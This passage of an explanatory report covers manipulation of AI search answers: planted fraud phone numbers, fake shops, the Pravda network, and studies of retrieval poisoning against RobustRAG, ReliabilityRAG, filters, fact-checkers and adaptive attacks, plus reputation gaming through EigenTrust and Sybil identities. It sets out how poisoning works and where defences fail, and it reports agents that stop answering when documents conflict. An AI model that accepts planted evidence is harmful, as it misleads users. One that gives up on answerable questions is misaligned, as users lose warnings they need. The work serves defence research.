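Models can also get an obscure subject wrong without much help from an adversary. Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation software, invented a brand called Xarumei and questioned eight AI products about it. In a preliminary round, some questions assumed events that had never happened, such as the sale of a defective product. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with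 the phone maker Xiaomi. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 correctly. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often didn't treat the brand as real because they couldn't find it. An investigator who saw only Perplexity's answers might have suspected an attack.

### Google's spam policy

Google's spam policies used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating its search systems "into ranking content highly", according to Search Engine Land. On May 15, 2026, Google extended the definition to cover manipulating those systems into featuring content prominently and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks these policies can lose its place in the results.

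In *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (2026), Ticong presents the change as following the BBC's investigation. Google describes it as a clarification of rules it already enforced, and PPC Land (2026) agrees that it introduced no new rules. The order of events doesn't show whether Germain's article prompted the change.

After the change, a seller can no longer argue that the rules only cover rankings. But Google still has to recognise the manipulation. Germain's article was fluent, contained no hidden text and appeared on a real journalist's website, so a spam filter would have had to detect that the contest didn't exist. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so an agent that uses another company's index depends on that company's rules.

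### Planted phone numbers

The best evidence of a criminal campaign involves fake customer support contacts. In September 2026, the company Vigilance Security described an operation it calls Dark Sourcery. The fraudsters publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages containing phone numbers, email addresses or login pages that they control. If a user asks a chatbot how to reach an airline, the chatbot may find one of these pages and give the fraudsters' number as the airline's, so the user can be deceived without visiting the page.

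Ariel Simon, the company's vice-president of research, said that the operators combined authoritative-looking websites, such as those of universities and public institutions, with forums, social networks and reviews. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports his account and gives the example of a fake support entry for HP printers. Other impersonated companies include Lufthansa, Delta Air Lines, Bank of America and Airbnb.

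The researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links or supposed software updates, and they called some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Those calls are strong evidence of fraud and rule out the possibility that the pages merely contained outdated numbers.

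It is less clear whether the fraudsters had AI in mind. Vigilance Security believes they did, partly because of the mix of sources. But the same pages could deceive someone using an ordinary search engine, and Gizmodo points out that con artists have seeded Google Search with fake support numbers for years. The total of 374 affected companies comes from Vigilance Security's own research and is not a count of victims or of chatbot answers that contained a fake support number. Vigilance Security says the campaign is still active and its full extent is unknown.

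Before Dark Sourcery, another security company, Aurascape, reported a similar campaign in December 2025. It believed this was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend scam phone numbers. The attackers had posted fake airline phone numbers on compromised government and university websites, as well as on blogs. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products that could present such numbers as authoritative. The two companies reported much the same method, but both sell protection against attacks and have a commercial reason to publicise them.

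Phone numbers suit this kind of attack well. General knowledge can help a model reject a miracle cure, but a fake phone number looks as plausible as a real one. Spreading the same number over many sites also creates fake corroboration, which often swayed the models in Metales and colleagues' experiments. And if a company publishes no support number, there is no official number to contradict the planted one.

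Forum moderators can notice planted recommendations earlier because the recommendations arrive as posts. After Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech published their study of WARP, forum communities reported being targeted. Moderators can see which accounts praise a product and in how many threads, so they are well placed to recognise an organised effort. They usually can't see whether an AI product later repeated the praise, and a covert advertiser may only want to reach the forum's human readers. Moderators' reports are evidence of attempts but give little indication of how often those attempts succeed.

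### Risky shops in shopping answers

In November 2026, news outlets reported on a test by Podqi, a company that protects brands against imitation. Working with Gauge, which analyses AI search, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy its products and whether it had regional websites. Podqi collected 2,265 answers from each service in September.

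Perplexity showed at least one risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all answers, so roughly 5% (0.09 × 0.57) presented one as a place to shop.

These results don't show that anyone built the sites to target AI. Podqi checked 4,437 domains and classed 718 as risky, but 367 were dead. A dead domain is a hazard because a fraudster could register it and open a shop there, but it isn't an attack. The other 351 were suspected fakes, and Podqi had no evidence of how they got into the answers. Fake shops existed long before chatbots, and a search agent will find them if they rank well.

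Questions about regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers, compared with 6% for questions about where to buy. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that the regional questions produced risky sites even for about forty brands that have no local shop. An agent asked for a brand's French website may find only one site that claims to be it. In answers to regional questions, 36% of the risky sites had a country or region in their names. Only one of the 82 affected answers to the "where to buy" question included a warning.

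ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of the answers in which it showed a risky site, and Perplexity in 2%. The warnings didn't always help. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT cautioned that cut-price marketplaces are full of copies and then cited a dead domain with Birkenstock's name in it.

Podqi chose the brands and wrote the questions in advance, and its list included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates don't describe everyday shopping. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) adds that one of the brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client. It also describes an earlier test by a company called Searchable, which asked the same three services more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but ChatGPT (4%) did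 slightly better than Gemini (5%), so the order of those two may depend on the test.

The rate is much lower if only malicious links count. The security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). The rate was probably low partly because large brands have well-known official websites. In Podqi's test, large brands were affected about half as often as others.

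#### Cases with clearer criminal intent

In some cases, the sites were almost certainly built for fraud. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT linked to cloned shops of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, and of the home furnishings chain Dunelm. The clones accept orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details, according to TechSpot. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January and no longer had an official website, according to Ask Silver, quoted by Futurism. Shoppers were still looking for the brand, and the clones had no official site to compete with. OpenAI said that it had removed the cloned sites from its search index.

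In May 2026, Microsoft described a malware campaign that used imitation download pages for HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, two popular hardware-checking tools. AI tools recommended the pages to users, and the downloads gave the attackers remote access to the users' computers. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites* presents this as attackers adapting search manipulation to AI, but doesn't explain how the attackers got AI tools to recommend the pages. They might have written the pages for AI systems, or the pages might simply have ranked well in search results.

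### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The network publishes millions of articles a year, yet few people seem to read them. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for programs that collect text for AI systems, a strategy they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, made the network widely known, and Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* repeats NewsGuard's account.

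In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false narratives about 33% of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed that this was cause for alarm. The researchers asked four chatbots about claims linked to the network, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. The answers referred to the network's websites 8% of the time, and many of those that did treated the websites' claims as doubtful.

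NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR jointly ran the newest audit, with data from July 2026. It covers Chinese and Iranian falsehoods as well as Russian ones, so it doesn't directly test the Pravda network. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | Scoring | Result |
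|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 narratives, each asked neutrally, in a leading way and as a propagandist might | 10 | Repeated, debunked or gave no answer | About 33% repeated |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Claims linked to the network | 4 | Counted repeated claims and references to the websites separately | 5% repeated, 8% referred to the websites |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 narratives, each asked neutrally and in a leading way | 6 | Debunked, muddled or failed | About 75% debunked |

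#### Why the rates differ

The wording of a question affects the result. A third of NewsGuard's 2025 prompts imitated someone who wanted help spreading the falsehood. Such prompts are a reasonable test of whether propagandists can use a chatbot, but a poor test of what it would tell a curious reader. Even a leading question is harder for a chatbot than being asked whether the event happened. NPR asked six chatbots "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about an attack that Russia had carried out, and all six rejected the premise.

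None of the audits sampled the questions people actually ask. NewsGuard starts from falsehoods it already knows are circulating, which makes sense for a stress test, but it means the percentages describe how a chatbot responds to a chosen set of difficult questions. Google objected to NPR's test for this reason, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began with an accurate reply or challenged the premise, analysed the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did none of these as complete failures and answers that did only some as muddled, so the quarter of answers that weren't debunks includes some that were partly right. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had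 never reported it. The answer added in its sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. It would probably count against Meta AI under a strict measure of adoption, but might not if any sign of doubt were enough to pass.

For these reasons, the fall from 33% to about 25% doesn't show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, and the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't mean that either count is wrong. Not all academic audits find low rates. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found failure rates similar to NewsGuard's.

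Lawfare cites an earlier NewsGuard audit, from July 2024, in which ten models repeated falsehoods 31.75% of the time. Those falsehoods came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that used fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". The audit centred on the Pravda network found almost the same rate, 33%, so that figure alone can't show that the network's enormous output had any special effect.

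#### Grooming or a lack of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. If a user asks about an obscure rumour that no established outlet has covered, a Pravda page may be among the few results that mention it. The chatbot then cites that page because it found nothing better, whether or not the network intended this. In their tests, chatbots mostly referred to the network on subjects that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

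Wack's working paper similarly reports that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The data-void explanation would also fit the hot-dog champion, the nonexistent regional shops and the clones of a retailer whose real website had closed.

The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. A propagandist who knows that chatbots rely on whatever they can find has good reason to publish on neglected subjects, or to invent a story that nobody else has covered. Such a campaign would produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. They more successfully challenge the idea that volume alone lets the network shape what chatbots say about everything. To test that idea, researchers would need to compare subjects that all have plenty of reliable coverage but different amounts of Pravda material. If the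 network's volume mattered by itself, chatbots should repeat more falsehoods on the subjects where it had published more.

Separating the effects of search from those of training would also help. All the chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, so a wrong answer might have come from a page found during the search or from something the model had learned in training. NPR noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or better sources may have been hard to find for those questions.

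In NPR's comparison, chatbots let falsehoods go unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. Chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates, so much of the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they handled the sources they found.

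There is better evidence that states can influence models through training, but it concerns government control of the media, a much older practice. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute the Chinese result to the government's hold over the media, which shapes a large share of what is published in Chinese. The Pravda network accounts for a far smaller share of what is published in English, and NPR asked all its questions in English.

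## Checking claims and combining documents

Suppose an agent's search on marrowleaf and warfarin returns ten pages, some of them written by the seller. The agent can't see who wrote which page, but it can read each page separately so that none affects how it reads another, discard pages that look suspicious, or look for further evidence before it repeats a claim. Researchers have tested all three defences, though often against attackers who weren't trying to get around them.

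### Answering from each document separately

A RAG system normally puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single planted passage can change how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which is designed to prevent this. It splits the passages into small groups and has the model answer the question from each group separately, so a planted passage can spoil only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

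Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a page that repeats "safe" forty times adds only one to the count. The model then writes the final answer from the keywords without seeing the passages again. The other version works token by token. The model computes probabilities for the next token separately from each group of passages, and the software combines them. No probability can exceed 1, so one group has only limited influence on the choice.

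These limits allow Xiang and colleagues to calculate the worst answer an attacker could cause for a given question. The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything and choose where the planted passages rank, but can plant only a fixed number of them. Most tests allowed one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under any permitted attack. For the other 33%, a successful attack might or might not exist. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

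The models in these tests, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the reasoning behind the guarantee applies to newer ones. The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. A page about marrowleaf that never mentions warfarin doesn't count as useful here.

### Where a majority stops working

Suppose that n documents each produce one answer, either true or false, and that m of the answers are false. The true answers win the vote if they outnumber the false ones:

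m < n − m, which means m < n/2

With ten answers, the seller loses with four planted pages, ties with five and wins with six. In practice, the seller may need fewer because some honest pages won't answer the question. If u pages give no answer, there are n − m − u true answers, and the condition becomes m < (n − u)/2. If four of the ten pages say nothing about warfarin, three planted pages are enough for a tie. An honest page that gets the answer wrong also helps the seller.

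Taking the median of several forecasts has the same limit. The median of seven forecasts is the fourth in order of size, so a single false forecast of 95% can move it only as far as a neighbouring honest forecast. But if four of the seven are false and all higher than the honest ones, the median is a false forecast.

Lu and Zhang ran into this limit when they tried the method on their news forecaster. The system made one forecast from each article it kept and one from no article, then took the median. With one planted article, 18% of forecasts flipped, compared with 56% without the defence. Lu and Zhang attribute the remaining flips to chance, although only 12–13% flipped by chance alone. With five planted articles, 52% flipped with the defence and 74% without it. The median covered only about seven forecasts, so five planted articles could supply most of them.

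The method also made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack. The average squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.222, apparently because the models no longer read many articles at once, which had pushed their probabilities up. A developer might therefore want to use the method even if attacks are rare.

Removing copies before the vote wouldn't stop a seller who writes each page separately. Isolation also fails when the truth is spread over several documents. In the *DRNOISE* tasks, no single record states the right answer, so the genuine records would produce no votes and the one false document would decide the answer.

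### Looking for the largest consistent group

Three of RobustRAG's designers also worked on a successor. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities loses too much information, which hurts performance on long answers and when there is no attack. Their system uses the separate answers only to choose which documents to keep:

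1. The model answers the question from each document alone.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The main model reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

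If three pages report that marrowleaf carries a bleeding risk and two call it safe, the system keeps the three pages that report the risk. If the split is two against two, the system uses search rank to choose between the sides.

Shen and colleagues prove that with a perfect contradiction detector, the system keeps every honest document and no planted ones if fewer than half are planted. For an imperfect detector, they assume that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the detector rarely makes errors. The chance of keeping any planted document then shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows.

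The error limit is strict. If there are h honest documents, the probability of wrongly marking two of them as contradictory must be below 1/(2h). With ten documents, two of them planted, the limit is 1/16, or about 6%. The detector Shen and colleagues chose makes errors on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those rates include other kinds of mistake, so the detector may still meet the limit, but the results give little reason for confidence that it does.

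A larger problem is that honest sources sometimes contradict each other, which the theory treats as a detector error. If two honest studies of marrowleaf reached opposite conclusions, the system would drop one before the main model could explain the disagreement, even though a patient might need to know about it.

The two teams also disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues consider it hard to manipulate because search engines have fought spam for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on it because an attacker can influence it. WARP supports Xiang and colleagues' caution, since it adds text to pages that already rank well.

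### Filtering suspicious text

A filter takes the retrieved documents and removes some of them before the model answers. It helps only if it removes a larger fraction of planted documents than of honest ones. Suppose there are P planted and H honest documents, and the filter keeps a fraction a of the planted ones and b of the honest ones:

planted share after filtering = aP / (aP + bH)

A filter lowers the planted share of the documents if it keeps a smaller fraction of the planted documents than of the honest ones, and raises it if it keeps a larger fraction. With four planted and six honest documents, the planted share starts at 40%. A filter that keeps all four planted documents and two of the honest ones raises it to 4/6, or 67%.

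#### Relevance

Something similar happened in Lu and Zhang's experiment. In their forecasting system, a language model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The planted articles averaged 5.8 and the real ones 3.4, because the planted articles, unlike most real news, were written for the question. One version of the system kept up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, and a stricter version kept up to five rated 5 or higher. The stricter version halved the maximum number of articles but reduced the average number of planted ones only from 4.1 to 3.7, so planted articles made up a larger share of what the model read.

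The stricter version was more accurate without an attack but slightly more vulnerable to one. Five planted articles flipped 77% of its forecasts, compared with 74% for the looser version. That difference is small enough to be chance, and it could also come from the stricter version's different instructions. The evidence that the share of planted articles rose is stronger than the evidence that this rise did much harm.

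#### Word density

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter against PoisonedRAG, whose texts pack the question and the false answer into a short passage. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved text. The software then measures how heavily the text uses words related to the question and that answer:

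density = (occurrences of related words) / (number of different words in the text)

The filter removes texts whose density reaches a cut-off. With GPT-4 writing the answers, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82–90% to 3–9% on three question sets. Results for MS MARCO show that the cut-off matters a great deal.

| Cut-off | Planted share of the texts used | Adversary's answer given | Correct answer given |
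|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 54% | 28% |
| No attack, no filter | 0% | 5% | 85% |

A low cut-off blocks the attack but also removes honest texts that the model needs, while a high one lets the planted texts through. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, and they fixed the number of planted texts at two of the four retrieved. The density measure would probably do worse against a long, chatty article about marrowleaf, because the extra text would dilute the telltale words. It might also remove an honest pharmacy page that opens with the patient's question and answers it in two sentences.

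#### Predictable wording

Lu and Zhang tried a perplexity filter, which flags unusually predictable text. When they set it to remove 5% of real news, it caught all the planted articles, or 92% when a different model did the scoring. They then generated new articles with more varied word choices. The filter caught only 31% of these, and the rest still flipped 67% of forecasts, compared with 75% without the filter.

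The filter detects the default style of language models. An adversary can vary that style, but an honest clinic that writes its patient leaflets with a language model has no reason to. Such a filter could therefore remove more honest pages than planted ones.

#### Standing apart from the other evidence

Some filters compare the retrieved texts with one another. One, RAGDefender, reportedly detected attacks with 94% accuracy, but Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, found that it caught only 27–38% of fluent false evidence written by a language model. They proposed a replacement, GLAD, which scores each retrieved sentence by how much its meaning and vocabulary differ from those of the others, then discards the ten most suspicious of twenty sentences.

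GLAD removed 70–86% of the false sentences, but discarding ten of the twenty sentences at random would have removed about 50%. The filter did little harm when there was no attack, and on the harder of two test sets it recovered 73–80% of the performance lost to the false evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that GLAD would protect a reading agent. Qazi and colleagues put false sentences only into the evidence used to train a fact-checking model, and the test questions came with clean evidence. The attacker also didn't know about the filter. Like a majority vote, GLAD favours whatever most of the texts have in common, so if the seller's pages filled the search results, it could treat a hospital's warning as the outlier.

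### Checking claims against further sources

A checker looks for outside evidence about a document's claims, whereas a filter judges the document by its wording or its resemblance to others. Zhu and colleagues added two forms of checking to DeerFlow and tested them with the same false research findings as in their other tests. In the first, they instructed the agent to treat what it read as unverified until it found a primary source or independent confirmation. In the second, a separate agent running on the same model searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and revised the report. The table gives the range of adoption rates across three models.

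| Defence | False conclusion adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions to verify claims | 37–57% |
| Separate agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both the instructions and the separate agent worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, the rate was 57% with the instructions, 58% with the separate agent and 62% with both. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but the second check didn't add much to the first.

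Zhu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, including the planted documents. Suppose a report on marrowleaf cites a 240-patient trial that found no interaction with warfarin. A checker that searches for "marrowleaf warfarin 240-patient trial" will probably find the seller's page first, because no other page matches those words so well. If the seller has published three such pages, the checker may conclude that independent sources confirm the trial. Searches for more specific false claims are more likely to return pages written by whoever made the claim.

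The five models that earlier classified all of these documents as false could search the web, but they couldn't find the documents there because the researchers never published them online. If the documents had been public, some of the models might have accepted them.

A checker is safer if it can consult a source that the adversary can't edit. To check a claimed clinical trial, it could search an official registry and treat a missing entry as a reason for doubt. Many claims can't be checked against a registry, so the checker must decide which other sources to trust.

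#### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

Dedicated fact-checking systems search more thoroughly by breaking a claim into smaller questions. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked two of these systems, DEFAME and InFact, both running on GPT-4o-mini. One claim was that Sean Connery had refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted text supports the claim as a whole by having friends of Connery confirm the letter. But it doesn't answer a smaller question, such as where the story first appeared, and searching for that leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

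Breaking up the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG. With planted texts equal to 8% of the clean evidence, PoisonedRAG reversed 57% of the verdicts of a simple fact-checker but only 42% of DEFAME's and 45% of InFact's. The reversal rates count only claims that the system had judged correctly before the attack.

The attack designed by He and colleagues guesses the smaller questions and plants false evidence for each. It also uses the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts to learn which evidence decided the case, so that it can contradict that evidence and concentrate on the questions that mattered most. With planted texts equal to 1% of the clean evidence, or about eight per claim, the attack reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. When the researchers spread the planted texts evenly across the questions, the rates fell to 35% and 34%. A fact-checker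 could hide its explanations, but honest readers need them to judge the verdict.

The attack on InFact reversed almost half of its verdicts, though only about 25% of the evidence it retrieved was planted. The m < n/2 limit applies to a vote between isolated answers, and a system that weighs evidence in other ways can fail well below that limit.

The attack succeeded against 56% of DEFAME's verdicts and 65% of InFact's, counting every wrong verdict, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". These totals include the 13–19% of cases in which a fact-checker changed a correct verdict to one of these two instead of reversing it.

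He and colleagues also tried several defences. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the reversal rate only to 39% for both systems. Another defence, nearly the opposite of GLAD's approach, removed groups of texts that were too similar. It cut the rate to 26% for DEFAME and 27% for InFact, preventing about two-fifths of the reversals, although He and colleagues describe existing defences as ineffective. It worked better against PoisonedRAG, probably because texts that address different questions are less alike and so less likely to be removed.

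### When attacker and defender both adapt

Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let both the attack and the defence change over three rounds. A language model wrote false documents, compared the attempts that worked with those that failed, and revised its strategies. The defence was a description of known attack strategies, added to the search agent's instructions. The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and put the false documents directly into the search results.

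They recorded two kinds of failure. In one, the agent accepted a false document as valid evidence. In the other, which they call paralysis, the agent noticed that the documents conflicted, couldn't resolve it and refused to answer. The table gives averages over all the models and question sets, calculated from the detailed results. The comparison is AuthChain, a fixed attack.

| Attack | Defence updated for this attack? | Accepted false evidence | Gave up |
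|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | No | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain | Yes | 24% | 14% |
| Adaptive attack, round 1 | No | 27% | 48% |
| Adaptive attack, round 1 | Yes | 17% | 44% |
| Adaptive attack, round 3 | No | 16% | 49% |
| Adaptive attack, round 3 | Yes | 17% | 48% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack is stronger than AuthChain, which is true if giving up counts as much as accepting false evidence. But AuthChain made agents accept false evidence more often, and the adaptive attack's advantage comes entirely from agents that gave up. The attacker also did not get better at deceiving an up-to-date defence, since agents accepted false evidence at about the same rate in the first and third rounds.

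The damage was still severe. The agents answered 82% of questions correctly without an attack, but only 29% in the third round with an updated defence. (A correct answer counted only if false evidence had played no part in the agent's reasoning.)

The models failed in different ways. On one question set, HotpotQA, the results for the third round with an updated defence were as follows:

| Model | Correct | Accepted false evidence | Gave up |
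|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 42% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 11% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 82% | 2% | 12% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was seldom fooled but rarely gave an answer. GLM-5.1 usually answered correctly despite the conflict, so conflicting documents don't have to stop an agent from answering. The description of the attacker's strategies raised GLM-5.1's share of correct answers in the first round from 30% to 82%.

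On the same question set, keyword and perplexity filters gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack, and RobustRAG gave moderate protection. Describing the attacker's strategies worked best, but a real defender would rarely have such a complete description. Recognising a strategy also didn't always protect the agent. In one third-round example, the attacker left most of the real data intact and changed a less noticeable detail, and the agent accepted the false detail even though it had identified the pattern of the attack.

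An agent that gives up on a question about drug interactions does less harm than one that calls a dangerous combination safe. But the user still doesn't get the warning that the two hospital reports support, and that may be good enough for marrowleaf's seller.

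## Source reputation and how it is gamed

An agent that can't settle a conflict from the documents alone could consider which source deserves more trust. If it knew that the hospitals' reports had usually been right, it could give them more weight than the marrowleaf seller's page. A *source reputation* is a score for how far to trust a source, based on its record, its links or ratings from others. Once agents rely on such scores, the seller has a reason to get a good one.

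### Where a score can come from

The simplest form of source reputation is a fixed list. An *allow-list* names the sources an agent may use, and a *block-list* names those it must ignore. Zhang and colleagues, for example, blocked eight sites with user-written content. A seller can't get onto an allow-list by manipulating other websites. But someone has to compile the list and keep it current, and it covers only the sources they thought of.

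*TrustRank*, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004 to fight search spam, starts with a small set of seed sites that experts have vetted. Trust spreads from these sites through their links and weakens with every step. If a health agency links to a hospital and the hospital links to a medical journal, the journal gains some trust although no expert has looked at it. The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. To gain trust, the marrowleaf seller would need a link from a site in that chain, which it might get by sponsoring the hospital's charity run.

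*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong and colleagues at Google, estimates how often a source is right instead of using links to judge it. Software extracts simple facts from a site, such as a person's nationality, and compares them with what other sites state. Over repeated rounds, it estimates the accuracy of the sources and the truth of the facts together. It also allows for its own extraction errors, so that a site doesn't lose points when the software misreads a fact. An obscure site can score well if its facts are right. But the comparison works less well for facts that few sites mention, such as the result of a new marrowleaf trial.

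#### Ratings by peers

Sources can also rate one another. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a system for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file. Each participant i counts its good downloads from participant j and subtracts the bad ones, which gives a rating s_ij. The system then scales each participant's ratings so that they add up to 1:

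c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Without scaling, a malicious participant could give its partners arbitrarily high ratings. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that a participant with a bad record and one that nobody has dealt with both receive zero.

A rating should count for more when it comes from a trusted participant, so EigenTrust weights each rating by the rater's own score. Because the scores depend on one another, it starts with a guess and repeats this update until they settle:

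t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

- t is the list of trust scores, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of scaled ratings. Row i shows how participant i divides its trust among the others, and the transpose, Cᵀ, lets the update add up what each participant receives.
- p is the list of *pre-trusted* participants' shares. If the operator pre-trusts only one participant, its share is 1 and everyone else's is 0.
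- a, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted participants in each round.

In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Kamvar and colleagues report that the system greatly reduced failed downloads even when up to 70% of participants conspired against it. They stress that the system depends on the pre-trusted participants.

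#### Two clinics that endorse each other

Suppose that four websites rate one another on marrowleaf. A hospital and a medical journal give all their trust to each other. The seller runs two fake clinics, A and B, which also give all their trust to each other. In a second version, the journal carelessly gives 20% of its trust to clinic A. When there is no pre-trusted source, a is 0 and all four sites start with equal scores. When there is one, the operator pre-trusts the hospital and sets a to 0.2.

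| Situation | Hospital | Journal | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honest site endorses a clinic, nobody pre-trusted | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No honest site endorses a clinic, hospital pre-trusted | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Journal gives clinic A 20%, nobody pre-trusted | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Journal gives clinic A 20%, hospital pre-trusted | 41% | 33% | 15% | 12% |

In the top row, the two fake clinics hold half of all trust merely because they exist. Eight fake clinics would hold 80%. In the third row, the journal passes some trust to clinic A in every round, and the clinics never pass any back, so they end up with all the trust.

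Pre-trusting the hospital cuts off clinics that no honest site endorses. When the journal does endorse clinic A, the returning trust limits the damage. Clinic A's score then satisfies

t_A = 0.8 × (0.2 × t_journal + t_B) = 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.33 + 0.12) ≈ 0.15

Clinic B still helps the seller. If the seller had only clinic A, and it endorsed nobody, EigenTrust would send clinic A's trust back to the hospital, and clinic A would score only about 7%. Adding clinic B as a second identity doubles that. Further clinics would add nothing to the seller's total unless honest sites endorsed them.

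The operator's choice of whom to pre-trust is therefore critical. If the operator pre-trusted clinic A by mistake, the two clinics would again collect all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues suggest pre-trusting very few participants, such as the designers of the network. This is harder on the open web, where no small group can judge every subject.

### Why Sybil identities are hard to prevent

The obvious remedy is to limit each party to one identity, which Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is practically impossible in a large network unless a central authority vouches for identities. The paper gave the attack its name.

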